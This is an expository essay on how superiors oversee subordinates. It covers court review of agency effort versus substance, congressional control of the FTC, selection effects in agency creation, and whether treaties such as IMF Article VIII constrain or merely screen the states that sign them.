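The idea that rewarding one task draws effort away from others comes from a 1991 paper by Holmström and Paul Milgrom. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes his move from narrow models of pay for performance to broader ones, in which employees have several tasks and firms also use many incentives other than money. His later work is therefore a reason not to read the informativeness principle as advice to reward whatever one can measure.

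Written reasons are a visible form of effort, so they may be useful even to a superior that can't follow them. Stephenson (2006), in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, applies the idea of costly signals, which Spence used to explain education, to courts' review of agency regulations. Suppose an agency would spend up to 10 units of effort on a regulation if the problem is serious and up to 4 if it is minor, and the court requires a report that takes 6 to write. The agency will write the report only for serious problems, so the court can infer from the report's length alone that the problem is serious. This works only if the agency and the court largely agree on which problems are serious. An agency with a fixed dislike of an industry would write the report even when the court would consider the problem minor.

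### Reviewing the work or the policy

Turner (2022), in *Reviewing Procedure versus Judging Substance*, shows that an overseer able to judge both an agency's effort and its policy can do better by reviewing only the effort. Knowing which policy the agency chose can weaken the overseer's threat to reject careless work.

In Turner's model, the agency knows how strict a policy the situation calls for. Say it calls for a strictness of 0 half the time, 1 in 40 percent of cases and 3 in 10 percent. The overseer always wants a policy one unit less strict than the agency does, and its loss is the square of the policy's distance from what it wants. Imprecise implementation adds 1 to the loss if the agency was careless and 0.5 if it was careful. If the overseer reverses the agency, the policy becomes 0 and is carelessly implemented, and the agency also suffers a penalty of 1.

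| Cost of care to the agency | Overseer's loss when reviewing procedure | Overseer's loss when reviewing substance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 (agency careful) | 1.1 (agency careful) |
| 1 | 1.5 (agency careful) | 1.6 (agency careless) |
| 3 | 1.9 (agency careless) | 1.6 (agency careless) |

An overseer that reviews only procedure doesn't know which policy it is judging. Its average loss is 2 if it lets careless regulation stand and 1.9 if it reverses it, so it will reverse careless work. The agency is therefore careful unless care is very burdensome, and because nobody checks the policy, the agency chooses the strictness it thinks right.

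An overseer that reviews substance would reverse a policy of 1, because it wants 0 in that situation. The agency avoids this by choosing 0 itself, which suits the overseer. But the overseer then sees only policies of 0 and 3, and would accept both even if the agency had been careless. The agency therefore takes care only when care is worthwhile for its own sake. In the middle row, this loss of care outweighs the overseer's gain from better policies.

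The agency's concealment can also hurt the overseer directly. Suppose the strictest situation calls for a policy of 1.5 instead of 3, and the overseer wants policies 0.7 less strict than the agency does. The overseer would reverse a policy of 1, because it wants 0.3, which is closer to 0 than to 1. But it would accept 1.5 if it believed the situation called for it. If situations that call for 1.5 are common enough, the agency can exaggerate by choosing 1.5 when it thinks 1 is right. Turner concludes in an appendix that whenever the agency exaggerates and an overseer of procedure would insist on care, that overseer does better than an overseer of substance. This is slightly too strong, because care may be so burdensome that the agency takes none under either kind of review. An overseer of procedure then reverses everything, and an overseer of substance could do the same, so the overseer of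 substance can't end up worse off.

Patty and Turner's *Ex Post Review and Expert Policymaking* identifies situations in which the possibility of rejection leads an expert to make "pathological policy choices". Turner's *Working smart and hard?* (2017) finds that review can change how hard an agency works even when nobody suspects it of subverting policy.

### Matching the observation to the doubt

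The case for observing only outcomes is strongest when a superior doubts its subordinate's competence but trusts its aims, can find out whether decisions were right, and would find the possible mistakes about equally harmful. If the superior can't judge the decisions, it can check how carefully the subordinate worked, but it should expect the subordinate to do too much of the kind of work the superior can see.

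Outcomes are less useful to a superior that doubts the subordinate's aims, because the two may disagree about which outcomes are right. The superior needs to see the facts together with the decision. Seeing the decision alone may push loyal subordinates to avoid any choice that a disloyal one would make. If the superior can't verify the facts, good written reasons won't show whether the subordinate complied, since a judge whose preferences are far from the superior's may put more work into an opinion to protect her rule. Prat's case for secrecy doesn't apply here, because the subordinate in his model wants only to look able and has no preferred rule to follow when nobody is watching.

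It also matters whether the subordinate knows what the superior will see, because that knowledge causes all the distortions in these models. If investors unexpectedly saw a year's bets that managers had thought were private, they would learn a lot about the managers' ability without having affected any of their decisions. This would work only once, because managers would expect it the following year. But a subordinate whose aims differ from the superior's should believe that the superior might examine any of its cases. Otherwise, it will comply only in the cases it expects the superior to see.

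A superior with both doubts therefore has to compromise, for example by examining a small random share of decisions in full. Courts have less choice than investors, because they can't keep a decision secret from the parties. But they can keep the judges' discussions and early drafts private, which lets a judge try out an unpopular argument without having to defend it in public.

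## The same problem with government agencies and treaties

Researchers who ask whether an agency obeys the legislature, or whether a treaty restrains the states that signed it, often start by counting punishments. Few punishments may mean that nobody is enforcing the rules, that subordinates comply because they expect enforcement, or that they wanted to do what the rules require anyway. Scholars in both fields have drawn firm conclusions from evidence that fits all three explanations.

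The parts of the court models have rough counterparts in the two settings.

| | Courts | Agencies | Treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | Higher court | Congress and its committees | The other parties, or an organisation acting for them |
| Disposition | Admit or exclude the evidence | Bring a case or drop it | Keep to the limit this year or exceed it |
| Rule | Cut-point for later cases | Policy on which cases to bring | Policy the state follows from year to year |
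| Review | Learn the facts and replace the decision | Hearings, budget cuts, new laws | Inspections, dispute panels, retaliation |

### A quiet Congress

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American laws on competition and consumer protection. In the 1970s it sued the largest oil companies and cereal makers and tried to restrict advertising aimed at children. By 1979, many people in Washington saw it as a runaway agency. Congress held hostile hearings, halted several of its projects and curbed its powers.

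Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, used the FTC to test whether agencies act independently or Congress controls what they decide. Their shorter 1982 account, *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, explains why the usual evidence can't settle the question. Supporters of the theory that agencies act independently pointed out that Congress rarely held oversight hearings, barely examined budgets and appointments, and often knew little about what agencies did.

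Weingast and Moran replied that a Congress in full control would look much the same. Its committees can reward agencies through the budget and influence appointments before any public hearing, and its members can rely on constituents to tell them about problems. Hearings and investigations are mainly punishments for agencies that depart from what Congress wants, and Congress has to use them less often when the threat of them works well.

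Suppose an inattentive Congress holds a hearing on an independent agency in one year out of ten, and a controlled agency strays, and gets a hearing, equally often. The probability of ten years without a hearing is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, under either theory. By Bayes' rule, a decade without hearings is therefore not evidence for one theory over the other.

Research that relies on hearings still faces this difficulty. Feinstein (2019) used data on hearings and found that independent agencies appear more independent of Congress as well as of the president. But in *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein also argues that hearings influence agencies through an implicit threat of legislation. If so, a committee might leave an agency alone because the threat has already made it comply, and a lack of hearings would be weak evidence of independence.

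### When the overseers change

To tell the theories apart, Weingast and Moran looked for changes in what the overseers wanted. If Congress controls the FTC, the agency's decisions should follow the preferences of the Senate subcommittee that oversees it. They measured those preferences with scores from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that rates legislators' votes. The scores correctly predicted 82 percent of senators' votes on FTC issues.

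From 1964 to 1976, the FTC's mix of cases changed with the subcommittee's scores. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a new consumer protection law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protects small businesses.

After the 1976 election, the subcommittee shrank from fourteen members to six, only two of whom had served on it before. Between 1977 and 1979, its average score fell from 57 to 26, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. Weingast and Moran concluded that the FTC had been following its overseers all along, and that the new subcommittee punished it in 1979 to reverse the old subcommittee's policies.

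The caseload figures are evidence for control, because a quiet but independent agency would have no obvious reason to follow small changes in a subcommittee's membership. But the figures stop in 1976, just before the largest such change. The FTC did not quickly follow that change, and Congress had to sanction it openly. Weingast and Moran attribute the delay to the many proceedings already under way and to the FTC's new chairman, Michael Pertschuk, who had been chief of staff of the old subcommittee's parent committee. Their explanation is plausible, but an independent agency would also have carried on until somebody stopped it. Congress's ability to stop the FTC therefore doesn't establish that the FTC had been obeying it earlier.

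Before 1977, the agency's leaders and the subcommittee seem to have wanted mostly the same things. In the court models' terms, the conflict region was small, so their agreement reveals little about who was in charge.

Two readers made related objections in letters to Regulation, the magazine that had published the 1982 account. Robert Katzmann pointed out that Weingast and Moran had ignored the House of Representatives, and that the subcommittee changed just as business lobbying grew more sophisticated and the public lost faith in regulation. Paul Chassy attributed the fall in Robinson-Patman cases to the departure of an earlier chairman, and the fall in consumer protection cases to the FTC's decision to write general rules instead of suing companies one by one. Weingast and Moran answered that such internal factors can't explain why the mix of cases followed the subcommittee's membership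 from year to year.

A trend that affects both the subcommittee and the agency would weaken that answer. Suppose a controlled agency shifts its caseload after 80 percent of changes in its overseers' views, and an independent one after 20 percent. If the odds that the agency is controlled start out even, observing one shift raises the probability of control to 80 percent. If public opinion also moves the independent agency, so that it shifts after 60 percent of such changes, the probability rises only to 57 percent. One sign of a general change in opinion is that Senator John Durkin, who had sat on the old subcommittee during its activist years, described the 1979 hearings and planned sanctions as "shock therapy for bureaucrats".

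Weingast and Moran later redid their analysis with Randall Calvert because the original statistics had serious problems, according to Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, an archived set of graduate students' notes.

### Several superiors

Terry Moe criticised the theory of congressional control in a 1987 article. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, his main complaint was that its supporters assumed that Congress controls agencies and illustrated how it could do so, without showing that it would. Members of Congress care about re-election, so they may notice that an agency has strayed but prioritise other work over correcting it.

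Moe also doubted that Congress could sanction agencies effectively. If an agency enforces a law too weakly, cutting its budget will weaken enforcement further. Congress also has difficulty passing new legislation, and the president chooses the agency's leaders. The comparison with courts is weakest here, because a congressional hearing, unlike Supreme Court review, leaves the subordinate's decision in place.

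An agency also has several superiors, including the president, both houses of Congress and their committees. According to Moe, the FTC had been a source of jobs for political allies until a critical report by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. President Nixon then appointed two successive chairmen who dismissed the patronage staff and made the agency an active defender of consumers. Congress accepted these changes but did little to cause them. A researcher who compared the FTC only with a Senate subcommittee would see both moving in the same direction and might credit the subcommittee instead of the president.

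Better evidence would come from periods when the superiors disagree, or when only one of them changes. If a subcommittee turns conservative while the president and the agency's leaders stay the same, a prompt change in the caseload suggests the subcommittee has influence. If the caseload changes only when the president appoints a new chairman, the president is the more likely cause.

Researchers also need to know what the agency would do if left alone. Clinton et al. (2012) note that tests of control have suffered because researchers have lacked any systematic way to measure agencies' preferences on the same scale as politicians'.

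### Agencies that Congress never creates

Unlike a higher court, Congress can also decide whether a subordinate exists at all. In *The Political Control of Bureaucracies under Asymmetric Information*, Banks and Weingast (1992) model an agency that can exploit knowing more than politicians about matters relevant to policy. Politicians foresee this problem and design agencies to limit it. Interest groups become influential because they can tell politicians how an agency is performing. According to Whitford's (2008) restatement of the argument in *A Test of the Political Control of Bureaucracies Under Asymmetric Information*, this matters most when an audit would be prohibitively expensive.

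The agency's private information might be about its costs. Suppose a programme is worth $10 million a year to the politicians who would create it, and is equally likely to cost $5 million or $8 million. Only the agency will know the true cost. It wants as large a budget as possible, so it will always claim $8 million. If nobody can check, the politicians gain $2 million. If an organised industry group can tell them the true cost, they gain $3.5 million on average. Politicians who need a gain of at least $3 million to justify the effort will therefore create the agency only if such a group can inform them.

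Banks and Weingast conclude that one major consequence of all this is that agencies serve organised interest groups. It also affects what researchers can learn from existing agencies. In the example, the politicians have no general ability to control agencies. Their control looks excellent because they never created the agencies they couldn't check, and every agency that exists charges its true cost. An observer might wrongly predict from this record that a new agency would also behave well with no interest group watching it.

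### Treaties that ask for little

States choose which treaties to write, and this creates a similar problem. By the early 1990s, scholars including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes had observed that states generally comply with treaties even though punishment is rare, and they inferred that enforcement matters little. They attributed most violations to ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes that governments can't control. They thought the best remedies were technical help, openness and better ways to settle disputes.

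In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) compare this inference to judging school orchestras by counting their mistakes. An orchestra that cuts rehearsals may make as few mistakes as before because it has switched to easier music. Similarly, states that can't enforce demanding treaties may sign undemanding ones and comply with those.

The counterpart of musical difficulty is what Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation, or how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation when states signed or from the trend before then.

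The two estimates can differ greatly. Suppose a country emits 100 units of a pollutant, and its emissions have been falling by four units a year. At that rate, they would reach 80 in five years.

| Treaty limit in five years | Depth measured from today's level | Depth measured from the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 15 | 0 |
| 75 | 25 | 5 |
| 50 | 50 | 30 |

The country's own policy already satisfies the first treaty's limit, so it can comply without changing anything. Because there is no conflict region, perfect compliance would reveal nothing about how the country would treat a limit of 50.

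Downs and colleagues use a model of tariffs to show why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Without a treaty, two states would each charge a 100 percent tariff. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each could gain more for a while by cheating. The other state can punish cheating by abandoning the treaty for some number of periods. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. In their example, where a gain next period is worth 95 percent as much as the same gain now, a 5 percent cut requires a threat of two periods of punishment. Even a threat to abandon the treaty forever can't sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent.

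States that can credibly threaten only brief punishments will therefore agree to small cuts, while states with strong threats could agree to much larger ones. Compliance would be 100 percent in both cases, and nobody would have to punish anyone, although cooperation would be much deeper in the second.

### Whether deep treaties need enforcement

Downs and colleagues acknowledge that showing how compliance rates can mislead doesn't prove that enforcement is important. They therefore looked at whether states often make deep agreements without it. They found few in arms control. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. They also cite studies suggesting that countries were already willing to make most of the cuts required by the Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that damage the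 ozone layer.

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. When governments agreed to lower many more trade barriers and created the World Trade Organization, they also removed this veto and made permission to retaliate almost automatic. This is consistent with Downs and colleagues' theory, which predicts that deeper cooperation comes with stronger enforcement.

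Treaties near the end of the Cold War are harder to classify, because they required large cuts in weapons but had little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues suggest that these agreements may be shallower than they look, because the Soviet political system was collapsing and would have produced fewer weapons anyway. They may be right, but it is uncertain how many weapons the Soviet Union would have produced without the treaties, and this uncertainty makes it easy to read a case that seems to contradict their argument as support for it.

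The rules on oil tankers are another hard case. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, to keep it from mixing with oil, and compliance became almost perfect. Port officials could inspect a ship's equipment much more easily than they could catch the ship polluting the ocean. They could also detain a ship that lacked the equipment, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues emphasise the penalty, while their opponents emphasise the visibility of violations. Both changed at once, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed, although it is hard to believe that inspection would have worked as well without the penalty.

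Treaties may also be shallow simply because governments see little benefit in deeper ones. In that case, stronger enforcement would not lead to much deeper cooperation. Downs and colleagues themselves think that new technology, changes in prices and new ideas have done more for international cooperation than all efforts at enforcement and dispute resolution.

### Whether signing changes what states do

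States also decide whether to join a treaty, whereas a court of appeals can't opt out of the Supreme Court's authority. The states that sign may be the ones that already intended to comply. Researchers have debated this most closely in the case of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. A state that accepts it promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports.

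*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons, 2000) found that accepting Article VIII made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, after controlling for economic conditions. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) reanalysed the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. In the raw figures, signatories had restrictions in 26 percent of the years observed and other states in 76 percent.

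von Stein compares that gap to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. The choice may reflect their health, so comparing the two groups afterwards won't show whether the drug worked. The Fund usually encouraged countries to remove their restrictions first and to sign afterwards. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions dropped sharply, from 70 to 31 percent. After controlling for economic conditions, von Stein could not distinguish the behaviour of states in those four years from that of states that had already signed.

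Some reasons for signing, such as a government's commitment to free markets, are hard to measure. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together: one for whether a state signs, one for whether a signatory imposes restrictions and one for whether a non-signatory does. This method allows the unmeasured influences on signing to be correlated with those on restrictions. Among signatories the correlation was −0.53, so the unmeasured influences that made states more likely to sign also tended to make them less likely to restrict payments. Von Stein concluded that the legal commitment itself had little power to constrain signatories.

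Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both screen and constrain. If breaking a treaty damages a government's reputation, governments that expect to break it will not sign, so we would expect a treaty that constrains to screen as well. They add that a government may remove restrictions before signing because it plans to sign, in which case the early change is partly an effect of the treaty.

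von Stein had anticipated this last argument. If governments reformed early to build a good reputation, they should have been reluctant to spoil it later, yet restrictions were more common in the years after signing than in the year of signing itself. This counts against the reputational explanation, but only moderately. The Fund generally did not let a country sign while it had restrictions, so the year of signing was bound to look unusually good.

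Simmons and Hopkins also object to the method because von Stein's equation for signing includes a variable that equals 1 only for states that have already signed. Because this variable predicts signing perfectly, its effect has no finite best estimate, and the results are unreliable. They then changed one feature of the analysis at a time to see why the two studies disagreed. All rows of the table except the last are for countries one year after their latest restriction.

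| Method | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions (percentage points) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons's original type of model (logit) | 26 | 20 to 32 |
| The same with a different probability curve (probit) | 22 | 17 to 27 |
| Simmons's model with von Stein's simpler control for time | 12 | 8 to 17 |
| von Stein's model with no correlation allowed | 16 | 3 to 31 |
| von Stein's full model | 13 | −4 to 29 |
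| Matching similar countries, year after signing | 24 | 4 to 43 |

Most of the difference between the studies disappears in the third row, before any correction for unmeasured reasons for signing. Adding that correction to von Stein's model lowers the estimate only from 16 to 13 points. The studies' results therefore differ largely because of how each accounts for persistence, meaning that a country that recently restricted payments is likely to do so again. Neither study shows which way of controlling for time is right.

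For the last row, Simmons and Hopkins paired signatories with similar non-signatories. They required both countries in a pair to have had restrictions in the same number of the four years before signing. They also checked that the two groups were similar in other ways that might indicate a commitment to free markets, such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the GATT. They found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signings.

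Their estimate of 24 points is close to Simmons's original figure, but the interval is wide enough to include von Stein's 13. Matching also can't remove unmeasured differences, and it changed which countries were compared. In the first matched sample, 66 percent of the countries that went on to sign still had restrictions the year before, so the sharp drop that von Stein found is mostly missing. The result suggests that signing can affect states that have not yet reformed, but it is less informative about those that reformed before signing. In a later review, Simmons called the available methods for dealing with these problems "highly imperfect".

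A change of government offers another way to separate the two effects. States can't formally withdraw their acceptance of Article VIII, so new leaders inherit a commitment they may never have chosen. Warren and co-authors, who also used matching, found that a shift in the executive's partisan orientation, left or right, affects whether a country complies, and that the effect of signing depends on such shifts. If new leaders who dislike the commitment still keep it, selection at signing doesn't explain their behaviour well.
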